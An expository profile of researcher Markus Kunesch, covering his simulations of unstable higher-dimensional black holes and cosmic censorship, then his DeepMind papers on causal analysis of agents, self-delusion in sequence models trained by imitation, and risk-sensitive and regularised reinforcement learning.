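# Markus Kunesch: from black-hole simulation to safety and education research at Google DeepMind

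## Cambridge, to 2019: simulating black holes that break apart

Markus Kunesch is a researcher at Google DeepMind whose first field was numerical relativity, solving Einstein's equations of gravity step by step on a computer. Kunesch's doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge is dated September 2018, and by November 2017 Kunesch was also affiliated with Queen Mary University of London. By 2021 Kunesch was co-writing papers with DeepMind's safety researchers. From 2024 Kunesch is credited on work on LearnLM, Google's effort to train its Gemini models to teach instead of only giving answers.

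Kunesch did a doctorate in Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics, as a member of the Centre for Theoretical Cosmology. In *Numerical simulations of instabilities in general relativity* (2018), Kunesch thanks Pau Figueras as supervisor and Ulrich Sperhake as co-supervisor. Kunesch also had an affiliation with Queen Mary, probably because Figueras moved there from Cambridge during those years. The notice for a Princeton talk on 14 November 2017 lists this affiliation. It ended in August 2018, according to a footnote in *End point of nonaxisymmetric black hole instabilities in higher dimensions* (Bantilan, Figueras and colleagues, 2019), which Kunesch co-wrote.

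### Singularities, horizons and cosmic censorship

Einstein's theory of general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. When enough matter collapses, the theory predicts a singularity, where the curvature grows without limit and the equations stop giving answers. Normally the singularity is inside a black hole, a region that light can enter but never leave. No signal from the singularity can cross the region's boundary, called the horizon, so the breakdown of the equations doesn't affect anything outside.

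In 1969 Roger Penrose conjectured that collapse always leaves a horizon around every singularity it produces. Physicists call this weak cosmic censorship, and a singularity without a horizon is called naked. Signals from a naked singularity could reach distant observers, who could not then calculate what happens next. Kunesch, still a doctoral student, explained why the conjecture matters in *Numerical relativity reveals possible violation of cosmic censorship in higher dimensions*, a February 2016 news item from the Centre for Theoretical Cosmology. If it is valid, he said, "we can safely predict the future outside of black holes". He described predicting the future from the present state of the universe as the ultimate aim of physics.

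The exact form of the conjecture has two conditions. The starting conditions must be generic, so a singularity that appears only when someone tunes a number to one special value does not count. Spacetime must also be asymptotically flat, meaning that far from the black hole, gravity fades and space looks empty and ordinary. The conjecture is that, under these conditions, "future null infinity", roughly the place where outgoing light ends up, is complete. In *The Weak Cosmic Censorship Conjecture*, a set of slides on the state of the problem, Figueras explains this in physical terms: observers can stay forever in regions of low curvature, do experiments there and predict the results.

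Our universe has four dimensions, three of space and one of time, but Einstein's equations work in any number. There is good evidence, though not a full proof, that a disturbed black hole in four dimensions settles down again. In higher dimensions it may not, so physicists test censorship in five or six. Saran Tunyasuvunakool, Kunesch's fellow student, gave another reason in the same news item: if censorship fails in higher dimensions, physicists can ask what makes four special.

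The simplest unstable case is the black string, a black hole drawn out along an extra dimension so that its horizon forms a long tube. Ruth Gregory and Raymond Laflamme discovered in 1993 that small ripples grow on such a tube if it is long enough relative to its thickness. The string swells in some places and thins in others, much as a stream of water from a tap does when it breaks into drops. In 2010 Luis Lehner and Frans Pretorius simulated this Gregory–Laflamme instability and saw bulges with thin necks between them. Each neck was itself a thin black string, so it grew smaller bulges and thinner necks of its own, more quickly. If each generation takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and the horizon shrinks to zero thickness. A horizon cannot split smoothly, so a singularity has to form at the break.

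This was not yet a counterexample to the conjecture, because a black string needs an extra dimension that closes up on itself, and such a spacetime is not asymptotically flat. Kunesch spent much of his doctorate investigating whether black holes in asymptotically flat spacetimes would break in the same way.

### GRChombo

Numerical relativity divides space into a grid of cells and solves Einstein's equations in small time steps. A horizon that keeps forming thinner necks is hard to simulate this way, because the cells must always be much smaller than the neck and nobody knows beforehand where the next neck will form. Most codes at the time used nested boxes of finer grid that followed the black holes. The user chose the box sizes in advance, which works well for two black holes in orbit.

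*GRChombo* (Clough, Figueras and colleagues, 2015) introduced a code that automatically adjusts where it simulates in finer detail. Kunesch was one of six authors and, according to the thesis, a core developer. The team released the code under an open-source licence in 2018.

Its method is adaptive mesh refinement. The program looks at how much some chosen quantity φ changes across each cell, with the three directions combined, and tags the cell if the change exceeds a threshold σ:

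√( Σᵢ [φ(x + δxᵢ) − φ(x − δxᵢ)]² ) > σ

The program then groups the tagged cells into rectangular boxes without including too many untagged ones. It counts the tagged cells in every slice of a box and cuts the box at an empty slice. If there is no empty slice, it cuts where the counts indicate the sharpest edge between tagged and untagged cells. It keeps cutting until the tagged share of each box passes a set fraction. Each accepted box gets a finer grid, and the program repeats the whole test on that grid, up to a maximum number of levels. The finer grid's cells are half as wide, and it takes two half-length time steps for each step of the coarser grid. The program then averages the fine values back onto the coarse cells.

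This saves a lot of computation, because twenty-odd halvings shrink a cell by a factor of millions, and the simulation uses cells that small only where it needs them. Even so, the main black-ring runs in Kunesch's thesis each took one to two months on 500 processor cores.

### Black rings in five dimensions

A black ring is a black hole shaped like a doughnut. Roberto Emparan and Harvey Reall found it in 2002 as an exact solution of Einstein's equations in five dimensions. Rotation holds it open against its own tension. A number v between 0 and 1 measures its thickness, and physicists call rings below 0.5 thin and rings above 0.5 fat. A very thin ring resembles a black string bent into a circle, but it sits in asymptotically flat space. Earlier work had shown that both thin and fat rings are unstable to small disturbances, but it was an open question where the instabilities lead.

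Figueras, Kunesch and Tunyasuvunakool (2015) answered this question for most of the range. They started from an exact black ring solution, added a very slight ripple and simulated how the ring evolved. *Physical Review Letters* published their paper, *End Point of Black Ring Instabilities and the Weak Cosmic Censorship Conjecture*, in 2016.

Rings fatter than about v = 0.6 quickly closed up into a spherical black hole. Between roughly 0.2 and 0.6, the group found an instability that no one had predicted, which they named "elastic" because it stretched the ring out of shape while hardly changing its thickness. To check that it was not just a late stage of the Gregory–Laflamme instability, they fitted the ring's gravitational waves with growing oscillations. They needed two, each with its own frequency and growth rate, to reproduce the signal well. At v = 0.3, the elastic instability had a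 growth rate of 0.169, against 0.092 for Gregory–Laflamme, in units set by the ring's temperature. The stretched ring sheds angular momentum in gravitational waves and collapses to a sphere before any neck becomes very thin. Even at v = 0.2, where the two rates are about equal, the thickness of the ring's thinnest part had only halved by the time the ring collapsed. Another group later confirmed the elastic instability with a calculation in the limit of very many dimensions.

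At v = 0.15 and below, the Gregory–Laflamme instability grows fastest, and the ring can no longer escape it. Kunesch describes two runs at this thickness. One started from a ripple with four crests and produced four large bulges joined by thin necks. By the end, the thickest part was 80 times as wide as the thinnest, but no second generation of bulges had appeared. The other run started from a mix of two-crest and four-crest ripples. The two-crest ripple stretched some of the necks and made them develop faster, and a second generation of bulges began to form.

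The computing resources ran out at that point, and nobody has seen a black ring break. Figueras and colleagues inferred the break because the necks resemble black strings, which kept thinning in Lehner and Pretorius's simulation. The inference is reasonable, because the necks change much faster than the rest of the ring, leaving little time for anything else to intervene. But it rests on two generations, and the picture of the second is indirect. The horizon had become too contorted for the group's horizon-finding program, so they drew a contour of a simulation variable that follows the horizon closely elsewhere.

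According to the thesis, Kunesch wrote the black-ring code in GRChombo, analysed the gravitational waves and ran about half the simulations, while Tunyasuvunakool wrote the horizon finder. Kunesch also worked out the coordinate conditions and the extra term that stopped the runs from crashing. Very steep gradients built up near the ring's singularity and eventually spoiled the calculation. The extra term smooths them, like artificial viscosity in fluid simulations, and acts only well inside the horizon, from which nothing can get out. To test the term's effect, the group varied the size of the smoothed region. The measured frequencies and growth rates differed by 2% or less between the two smallest settings.

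### Spinning black holes in six dimensions

Simulating a ring for longer would have taken too much computation, so the group looked for a black hole that breaks apart but is less demanding to simulate. They chose the Myers–Perry black hole, the higher-dimensional relative of the ordinary rotating kind. In six dimensions, its spin has no upper limit. A fast-spinning one flattens into a pancake, and a thin enough pancake has its own form of the Gregory–Laflamme instability, called the "ultraspinning" instability.

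In *End Point of the Ultraspinning Instability and Violation of Cosmic Censorship*, Figueras, Kunesch and colleagues (2017) followed the ultraspinning instability much further than anyone had followed a ring's. Lehner, who had worked on the black-string simulation, was a co-author. They imposed axial symmetry, so that the black hole looked the same from every angle around its axis, which removed one dimension from the calculation. The smaller calculation let them use up to 22 levels of refinement.

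First, a ring with 98 to 99% of the mass and nearly all the angular momentum forms at the rim of the pancake, leaving a thin membrane in the middle. The membrane then gathers into smaller concentric rings with even thinner membrane between them, and the process repeats. The group recorded five generations in one run. The times below are in units set by the black hole's mass, and the waits and ratios are calculated from them.

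| Generation | Time it formed | Wait since the last | Wait as a fraction of the previous wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8 | | |
| 2 | 36.45 | 4.65 | |
| 3 | 36.78 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 36.916 | 0.136 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 36.952 | 0.036 | 0.26 |

The waits do not shrink by a fixed factor, so the simple argument for black strings does not carry over. Figueras and colleagues used a bound instead. Suppose no wait is ever longer than 0.41 times the one before it. Then all the waits together, however many there are, come to at most 4.65 × (1 + 0.41 + 0.41² + …), which is 4.65/(1 − 0.41), or about 7.9. The black hole must therefore break before

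31.8 + 4.65/(1 − 0.41) ≈ 39.7.

This limit is generous, since starting the same sum from the last measured wait lowers it to about 36.98. Both calculations assume that the unsimulated generations behave like the few the group simulated.

A second measurement does not rely on that assumption about waits. The group tracked the thinnest point of the membrane and found that its thickness Z fell in proportion to the time left, Z = α(t_c − t), where t_c is the moment of breaking. The constant α was about 0.0099 in every run, whatever the starting spin. Drops of water pinch off by a similar law. The thickness measurement is the better evidence, because the group also reported that the exact pattern of small rings in the middle changed with the grid settings and did not converge as they refined the grid.

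The simulations' weak point was the symmetry they imposed. A real disturbance would be lopsided, and a lopsided spinning black hole gives off strong gravitational waves that carry away its spin, which might stabilize it before it could break. In 2017, Kunesch and his coauthors expected the ring-forming instability to break the black hole first if the spin was high enough, but their simulations could not show this.

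Two years later, Bantilan, Figueras, Kunesch and Rodrigo Panosso Macedo dropped the assumption of axial symmetry and simulated black holes in five, six and seven dimensions. In five dimensions, all the black holes they tried were stable. In six, those with a dimensionless spin of 0.7 were stable, but those with a spin of 0.8 or more grew into a rotating bar, which emits strong gravitational waves. One black hole that started with a spin of 1.5 lost 31% of its mass this way before settling down, compared with about 4.6% for the first merger that LIGO detected. All the black holes that settled ended with nearly the same spin, about 0.63, and the team had no explanation for this.

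Gravitational waves can therefore stabilize an unstable black hole, but not always. In another simulation, also at a spin of 1.5, the group added no ripple, and rounding errors in the computation were enough to start a different deformation. The black hole turned square, its corners grew into four long arms, and the arms began to bulge. The arms hold little mass, so this shape radiates at least a hundred times less energy than the bar does. The group argues that the waves can no longer stabilize the black hole at this point, because the Gregory–Laflamme instability grows exponentially while the waves reduce the spin only as a power of time. This simulation also stopped early, after the first generation of bulges, because continuing it required too much computation.

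This partly answers the objection about symmetry. The black hole does not need a perfectly symmetrical start to break apart, but the outcome depends on how it is first disturbed. The 2019 simulations reach a spin of only 1.5, just below the 1.572 at which the ring-forming instability begins, so the two instabilities never competed directly.

Another objection is that the conjecture covers only generic starting conditions, and an unstable black hole is a special one. Bantilan and colleagues replied that collisions between black holes might well produce fast-spinning ones, but left it to others to demonstrate this. In his slides, Figueras argues that the result is generic, based on later work with Tomas Andrade and Sperhake.

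### Later checks, and the case of four dimensions

For more than a decade the argument depended on one simulation of black strings, by Lehner and Pretorius, that no one had independently reproduced. Figueras, França and colleagues repeated it with GRChombo, without Kunesch, in *The endpoint of the Gregory-Laflamme instability of black strings revisited* (2022). They confirmed the main result, that the string pinches off in a finite time, but not Lehner and Pretorius's estimate that each generation takes about a quarter as long as the last. In the new run that most closely matches the original, the generations formed at times 69, 117, 122.8 and 126.47, so the ratios of successive waits were about 0.12 and 0.63. From the third generation on, bulges drift along the string and stretch the necks, and the ratio does not stay constant.

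The revision does little to weaken the work on rings and spinning black holes. The ring paper relied on black strings more for the outcome than for the timing, and the six-dimensional paper had already reported uneven waits and explained them by similar drifting. Figueras and colleagues also point out that the computation a run needs grows exponentially as the break approaches, so no computer will ever reach it and the last step will always be an extrapolation.

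It is also unsettled whether such a break would violate the conjecture as mathematicians state it. The simulations follow the apparent horizon, a surface that a program can find from data at a single moment. The event horizon, the true boundary of what can escape, depends on the whole future. In the thesis, Kunesch describes a way the conjecture could still hold, in which the curvature outside grows arbitrarily large but becomes infinite only on the event horizon itself, leaving future null infinity complete. Distant observers would still see regions where general relativity is probably no longer enough. The title of the 2017 paper includes the word "violation", whereas Bantilan and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether the singularity is visible from far away.

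These results don't refute cosmic censorship in four dimensions. Figueras and colleagues know of no counterexample there in any astrophysical setting, though nobody has proved the general case. Matthew Choptuik found a naked singularity in simulations of a collapsing field, but only by tuning the field's starting strength to exactly the value at which a black hole just forms, and the conjecture covers only generic cases. In the abstract of the Princeton talk, *Investigating Singularities with Numerical Relativity*, Kunesch (2017) concluded that if cosmic censorship does hold in our universe, it is a special property of four dimensions.

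## DeepMind, 2021: experiments on agents and delusions in sequence models

Kunesch moved to DeepMind, Google's AI research company in London, some time between August 2018, when the Queen Mary affiliation ended, and March 2021. The publications do not give a date, and the affiliations in the physics papers are not a reliable guide to it. A summary of the GRChombo code published in January 2022 (Andrade, Areste Salo and colleagues, 2022) still listed Kunesch, a co-author, at Cambridge, though Kunesch had by then co-written at least two DeepMind papers.

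The earliest sign of Kunesch's move to DeepMind is a software citation dated 2020. The page for *Optax*, DeepMind's library for training neural networks, credits Kunesch as one of about forty authors of the company's tools for JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing. DeepMind (2020) described several of these tools in a December post, including Chex, which researchers use to test their code. The citation does not show which tools Kunesch worked on. DeepMind has edited the page since 2020 and could have added names later, so the first firm date is 5 March 2021, when Kunesch appeared as an author on a paper from DeepMind's safety-analysis group.

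Pedro Ortega led that group. Ortega writes in *CV and Bio* that he took a doctorate in machine learning at Cambridge, works on the formal principles of intelligent systems, and has since left DeepMind and founded a company called Daios AI. The March 2021 paper lists all nine of its authors under "AGI Safety Analysis" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They include Grégoire Delétang, Tim Genewein, Jordi Grau-Moya and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. An October 2021 paper gives the team affiliation only to Ortega, Kunesch, Delétang, Genewein and Grau-Moya, and lists Legg under DeepMind as a whole. Besides the two papers on cause and effect described here, the group worked on risk and uncertainty.

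### Finding out what drives an agent

An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Training a modern agent means adjusting the numbers in a neural network until the agent's actions earn high rewards. Nobody writes the rules it follows, and people cannot tell from those numbers why it acts as it does. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) starts from the premise that people need understandable explanations of an agent's behavior before they can deploy it safely, and that watching the agent is not enough to find those explanations.

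One of its examples is a maze that forks left and right, with a reward pill at one end and a floor of either grass or sand. In ordinary runs, the type of floor is correlated with the position of the pill. Two trained agents both reach the pill nearly every time, but one follows the pill and the other follows the floor. An observer of these runs would probably conclude that both are looking for the pill.

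More observation of the same kind would not distinguish the two agents, because it yields only conditional probabilities. P(turns left | pill on left), for example, is the share of left turns among the runs in which the pill happened to be on the left. It is close to 1 for both agents, but the floor also pointed left in those runs, so this probability is not enough to determine which cue mattered.

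An analyst can separate the cues by intervening, which means setting a variable from outside so that its value no longer depends on its usual causes. The notation is do(pill on left). Suppose the analyst places the pill on the left and leaves the type of floor to chance. The agent that follows the pill still turns left. For the agent that follows the floor, the probability is an average over the two floors:

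P(turns left | do(pill on left)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

In the experiment, the agent that followed the floor found the pill only about half the time once the pill's position no longer matched the floor. Intervening on the floor steers this agent but does not affect the one that follows the pill.

The group used the same procedure throughout. The analyst explores the agent's behaviour, picks a few variables that seem to matter, and draws a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The analyst then estimates the probabilities for each arrow from runs of the agent, some of them manipulated, and uses the model to answer questions, including ones about situations that never occurred.

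The maze addresses the first of six questions, whether a suspected cause has an effect or is only correlated with it. Another question is whether an agent uses internal memory. An agent sees a cue, walks down a corridor and must then turn according to the cue. It could store the cue in its network, or it could walk along the left or right wall so that its position records the cue. Pushing the agent to the opposite wall halfway down the corridor shows which it does, because an agent that relies on its position will then turn the wrong way.

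The remaining cases are about whether a skill carries over to new surroundings, what an agent would have done if a different gate had been open, which of two agents moving together is copying the other, and the route by which one variable affects another. The gate question is the most demanding because it concerns a run that has already happened. The analyst has to infer the hidden circumstances from that run, change the gate in the model and work out the new result.

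The method depends on small simulated worlds that the analyst can restart, rearrange and run as often as necessary. It also depends on the analyst thinking of the right variables. If nobody had suspected that the floor mattered, no experiment would have varied it, and the two agents would still look alike. The paper provides stronger evidence that observation can mislead than that this procedure would work on a large system in the open world.

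Other DeepMind researchers continued in this direction, describing causal experiments to test whether a system contains an agent (DeepMind, 2022). The post represents a system as a diagram with separate symbols for chance events, decisions and the utility, or reward, that an agent seeks. Dashed arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, presented in 2025, Bellot, Richens and Everitt asked how well an observer can predict an agent in an environment that has changed. They call an agent "weakly predictable" there if the observer can prove that at least one action would be sub-optimal. This is enough to predict the agent's choice when it has two options, but with ten it may rule out only one.

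Kunesch is seventh of the nine authors of the March 2021 paper, which does not state who did what.

### Prize or frog

By October 2021 the group had turned to sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word in a text. The success of large language models, which are sequence models, suggested a simple way to build agents. Developers could record experts at work, train a model to predict the expert's next action, and have the agent carry out the predicted action. Such an agent might learn many tasks from recordings alone, without the effort of training on rewards.

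In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues showed that this does not work in general, even if the model predicts the expert perfectly. Their smallest example has two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

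Write Θ for the box with the prize and A for the box opened. When the model watches the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ=1 | A=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

In the calculation, 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 if the prize is there, and 0 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 if the prize is in box 2. The model therefore predicts a prize with probability 1, which is correct because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

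When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, say box 1, because the expert opened each box half the time. If it then conditions on its own choice, the calculation above again gives a probability of 1 that it will find the prize. The result would have been the same if it had picked box 2.

The mistake is in the 1 and the 0. They describe someone who knew where the prize was, and the model did not. Its chance of picking box 1 was some number q, the same wherever the prize was. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, q takes the place of both figures and cancels:

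P(Θ=1 | do(A=1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The chance of a prize is then

P(prize | do(A=1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

which is correct, since a blind guess says nothing about the boxes.

Ortega and colleagues call the error self-delusion. It occurs only when there is a confounder, a hidden fact that influences both the expert's action and its result. If the model is shown where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The calculation also requires knowing the direction of causation. If someone put the prize into whichever box the model chose, a prediction of 1 would be right.

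Ortega and Daniel Braun had described the problem in 2010, before Kunesch began publishing on black holes. The 2021 paper applied their idea to the large sequence models that had appeared since then and presented a different way to train them.

### Why experience may not correct the error

The model may not notice its mistake even when it finds a frog. The paper's other example, a slot machine with five arms, shows why. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert is less reliable than before, pulling the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. At the start, every arm has a 1 in 5 chance of being the best.

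Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own action, the probability that arm 3 is the best becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the expert's 0.6 and 0.1 drop out:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.25 / 3.25 ≈ 0.08

A losing pull should reduce the estimated probability that the chosen arm is best from 20% to 8%, but conditioning on the model's own pull raises it to 33%. The expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any other arm, so each pull multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen arm by six, while a loss divides them by only three. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds, making the model more confident in a bad arm.

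The paper shows three runs of twenty pulls for each method. In two of the three conditioning runs, the model settled on a wrong arm. In one of those, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times in all. In all three intervening runs, the model tried several arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end.

But these runs do not fit the probabilities given in the paper. A model that imitates an expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time should never choose any arm with more than 60% probability, yet one run has eighteen pulls of arm 3 in a row. The chance of that is at most 0.6¹⁸, about 1 in 10,000. Perhaps the group used a more reliable expert in the runs than the one they describe. The calculation above does not depend on the runs and is the stronger evidence.

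The intervening model uses Thompson sampling, an already known strategy. It samples an arm according to the probability, given the evidence so far, that the arm is the best, and then acts as the expert would if it were. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's.

### Language models and goals

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. A language model normally conditions on both as a single text. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that offers cheeseburgers. The customer corrects this to tacos and the assistant agrees, but it offers cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. According to the group, the assistant treats its own sentence as if it came from someone who had seen the menu.

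They also describe an extreme case in which a model writes a large amount of text that later goes into its training data. Learning from that text would only confirm the model's biases.

The same reasoning applies to some sequence models of the time that took a desired score as input and predicted the actions that usually came before such a score. High scores in the recordings also tend to come from favourable hidden circumstances. Conditioning on a high score therefore makes the model act as if the circumstances were favourable, although asking for the score doesn't make them so.

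The harm this does in practice depends on how much the model can observe. If the conversation or the camera image makes the hidden facts clear, the difference between conditioning and intervening is small, and Ortega and colleagues expect many real tasks to be like that. They expect problems when observations are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more. They derived this from the probabilities and did not measure how often it happens in a working language model.

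### Training with an expert present

As a remedy, they proposed training the network to treat its own actions as interventions. Each round begins with a random task, such as a new placement of the prize. The expert sees the facts that are hidden from the model.

Training on observations is standard. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next observations, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that occurred. The paper calls this factual teaching.

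For actions, the model first assigns probabilities to what the expert would do. It then samples an action from those probabilities, carries it out and adds it to its history. The expert then reveals what they would have done in the same position. The penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, whatever the model did. The group calls this counterfactual teaching because the training signal concerns an action that perhaps nobody took.

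In the box example, the model opens box 1 in half of the training rounds, and the prize is there in only half of those. The network therefore learns to predict a prize with probability ½ after its own choice, whereas in the recordings of the expert, every opened box contained a prize. The new training works because it gives the network examples that the recordings lack, of actions taken without knowing where the prize is.

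In DAgger, an existing method, an expert also corrects a learner in situations the learner has got itself into, but the aim is to deal with unfamiliar situations. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion remains however good the predictions are, because the recordings leave out what the expert knew.

The main drawback is that the expert has to be there during training, know the hidden facts and respond to whatever the model does. Most of the data that makes sequence models attractive is old recordings. If the expert opened box 2 in a recording and the model opens box 1, the recording doesn't show how the expert would have responded. Switching to a recording that begins with box 1 doesn't help, since the prize may have been somewhere else when the expert made it. More recordings don't solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues left it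 open, but thought a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden facts could be.

In conversation, either party can produce any word, so the network has the added difficulty of learning each word both as an observation and as an action. For a history of three symbols with two possible values each, this raises the number of cases from 2³ = 8 to 4³ = 64.

Kunesch is second of the paper's nineteen authors, after Ortega. In machine learning, authors listed near the front have usually done a large share of the work. The asterisk beside the first five names marks the safety-analysis team, not equal contribution.

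### How later work used the result

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the example with the boxes from *Shaking the foundations*. Like the paper, it attributes the delusion to conditioning on actions instead of treating them as interventions.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) goes further and proposes a way to measure the problem, under the name "auto-suggestive delusion". It compares p(a|s), the actions of someone who knows the hidden state s, with p(a), the actions of a model that does not:

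λ = D_KL( p(a|s) ‖ p(a) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows the more they differ. In the box example, the expert opens the right box with probability 1 and the model with probability ½, so λ is log₂(1/½), or 1 bit.

The measure reflects the model's uncertainty, whereas the 2021 paper by Ortega and colleagues was about false certainty after acting. A model that correctly treats its choice as an intervention still has to pick its first box at random, and it also scores 1 bit.

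The 2024 paper treats old recordings as more useful. It recommends training on them first, so that the model learns the structure of a task, such as the rules of a game or the grammar of a language, which takes most of the data. A shorter period of online training, on the correct distribution of actions, can then remove the delusion, and the paper includes an experiment to demonstrate this. This makes the problem of offline data less serious but doesn't solve it, because the last stage still needs live interaction, which recordings cannot provide.

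## DeepMind, 2021 to 2022: risk, robustness and uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting, receiving a number called the reward, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more. It is usually trained to maximise its average reward, so a steady reward and a gamble with the same average count as equally good.

Ortega's safety-analysis group thought this indifference could be dangerous in real use. Alongside its work on cause and effect, the group wrote three papers on making agents more careful between November 2021 and September 2022. Kunesch co-wrote all three.

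### Gambles with the same average

Designers cannot foresee every problem an agent will face in use, including false assumptions, gaps in the data and attacks on the system. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) argued that such problems can easily derail an agent that optimizes only its average reward. Kunesch is the third of seven authors, all listed in the paper under the safety-analysis group.

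They replaced the average with the free energy, a measure that Ronald Howard and James Matheson had proposed for this purpose in 1972. For an uncertain reward X, it is

F = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

where E means the average and β expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If β is negative, bad outcomes count for more, and as β falls towards minus infinity, F approaches the worst possible outcome. If β is positive, good outcomes count for more. Near zero, F is the ordinary average. When the outcomes follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, the formula simplifies to the Gaussian free energy:

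F = mean + (β/2) × variance

Suppose two gambles both pay 10 on average, but gamble A has a variance of 1 and gamble B a variance of 9.

| β | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.5 | 5.5 | A |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | either |
| +1 | 10.5 | 14.5 | B |

With β = −1, B would have to pay 14 on average before the agent valued it as highly as A.

The new part was a way to learn this value from experience. An agent can learn an ordinary average one outcome at a time, by moving its estimate v a small fraction α of the way towards each new outcome x. This doesn't work for the free energy, because the logarithm comes after the averaging. In 2002, Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier had proposed giving disappointments a larger weight than pleasant surprises. That produced cautious agents, but their estimates had no exact relation to the free energy. Delétang and colleagues made the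 weight depend on the size of the surprise:

v ← v + 2α · σ(x − v) · (x − v), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−βz))

At β = 0, σ is always ½, so the rule is ordinary averaging. At β = −1, the weight 2σ is 1.76 for an outcome 2 points below the estimate and 0.24 for one 2 points above it, so the estimate falls below the average.

For Gaussian outcomes, the estimate v stops falling exactly at the free energy. Outcomes at a distance d above v are exp(−2d(v − mean)/variance) times as likely as those the same distance below, and the rule gives them exp(βd) times the weight. These two factors cancel at every distance when v = mean + (β/2) × variance, which is the free energy of a Gaussian.

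The group first tested the rule on 4,000 random numbers at a time. The estimates settled around the right values when the numbers were Gaussian, but at wrong ones when they were spread evenly between −2 and 2. Even then, a higher β still gave a higher estimate.

Next, agents had 25 steps to reach a pill worth one point, and lost a point for every step they spent in water. At each step, wind had a 50% chance of pushing them in a random direction. The cautious agents took the longest path, well away from the water, while the risk-seeking ones walked beside it. Time in the water rose steadily with β. The neutral agent earned the most on average, since the most cautious one sometimes failed to reach the pill.

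In the last experiment, agents chose repeatedly between a fixed payment and a random one. As expected, agents with a higher β generally accepted the random payment on worse terms. But the two cautious agents chose more or less at random over a wide range of payoffs, which the group couldn't clearly explain. They guessed that a cautious agent treats the world as an opponent, against which it helps to be unpredictable.

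The experiments support the rule as a simple way to make an agent more or less cautious, but β has an exact meaning only for Gaussian rewards. Delétang and colleagues nevertheless expected the rule to become "an integral part of future deep RL algorithms". Researchers have since applied the free energy to language models, but it dates from 1972, so this is weak evidence of the 2021 rule's influence. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses it for the opposite purpose, with a positive β so that a model whose answers cluster around a few options will explore others.

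### A penalty that works like an opponent

Many training methods penalize an agent for departing from a default policy, where a policy is the set of probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. The same seven authors studied this penalty in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), with Rob Brekelmans of the University of Southern California as first author and Kunesch as fifth. They showed that training with the penalty is the same as preparing for an opponent who tampers with the rewards.

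Write π(a) for the probability that the agent takes action a, and π₀(a) for the default probability. The agent maximises

average reward − (1/β) × D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

D_KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this formula β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β makes it heavier.

Now imagine that an opponent sees the agent's policy and subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action. A negative Δ(a) raises the reward. The opponent has to keep within a limit:

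Σₐ π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1

Within this limit, the most harmful choice is

Δ(a) = (1/β) log( π(a)/π₀(a) )

This reduces the agent's reward, averaged over its own actions, by exactly (1/β) × D_KL(π ‖ π₀), which is the penalty. Subtracting the penalty therefore gives the reward the agent would have left after the worst permitted attack.

One of the paper's examples has two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, each with a default probability of ½. With β = 1, the best policy takes the better action 57% of the time. The opponent does the most damage to this policy by lowering the reward of 1.1 by 0.14 and raising the reward of 0.8 by 0.16, which gives the agent 0.96 whichever action it takes. If the agent always took the better action, the opponent could cut that reward by up to log 2, or 0.69, leaving 0.41. Choosing partly at random therefore earns the agent slightly less when the rewards are correct,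 but limits its loss when they are wrong.

Ortega and Daniel Lee had described such an opponent for single decisions in 2014. Brekelmans and colleagues worked out which reward changes the opponent can make, and extended the analysis to sequences of decisions and to other penalties. They also explained why earlier work had suggested that a heavier penalty could make an agent less robust: that analysis had left π₀ out of the limit. In the example, omitting π₀ gives a sum of 1 + 1 = 2 for the original rewards, which breaks the limit, whereas including it gives ½ + ½ = 1.

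For any change of rewards within the limit, the agent's average reward is guaranteed to be at least the value of the penalised objective. A heavier penalty extends the guarantee to larger changes but lowers this minimum. The guarantee does not cover a change that makes every action in a situation worse, because the sum would then exceed 1. The opponent must offset each cut by raising another reward in the same situation. The guarantee also does not cover changes in how the world responds to actions, such as a floor becoming slippery.

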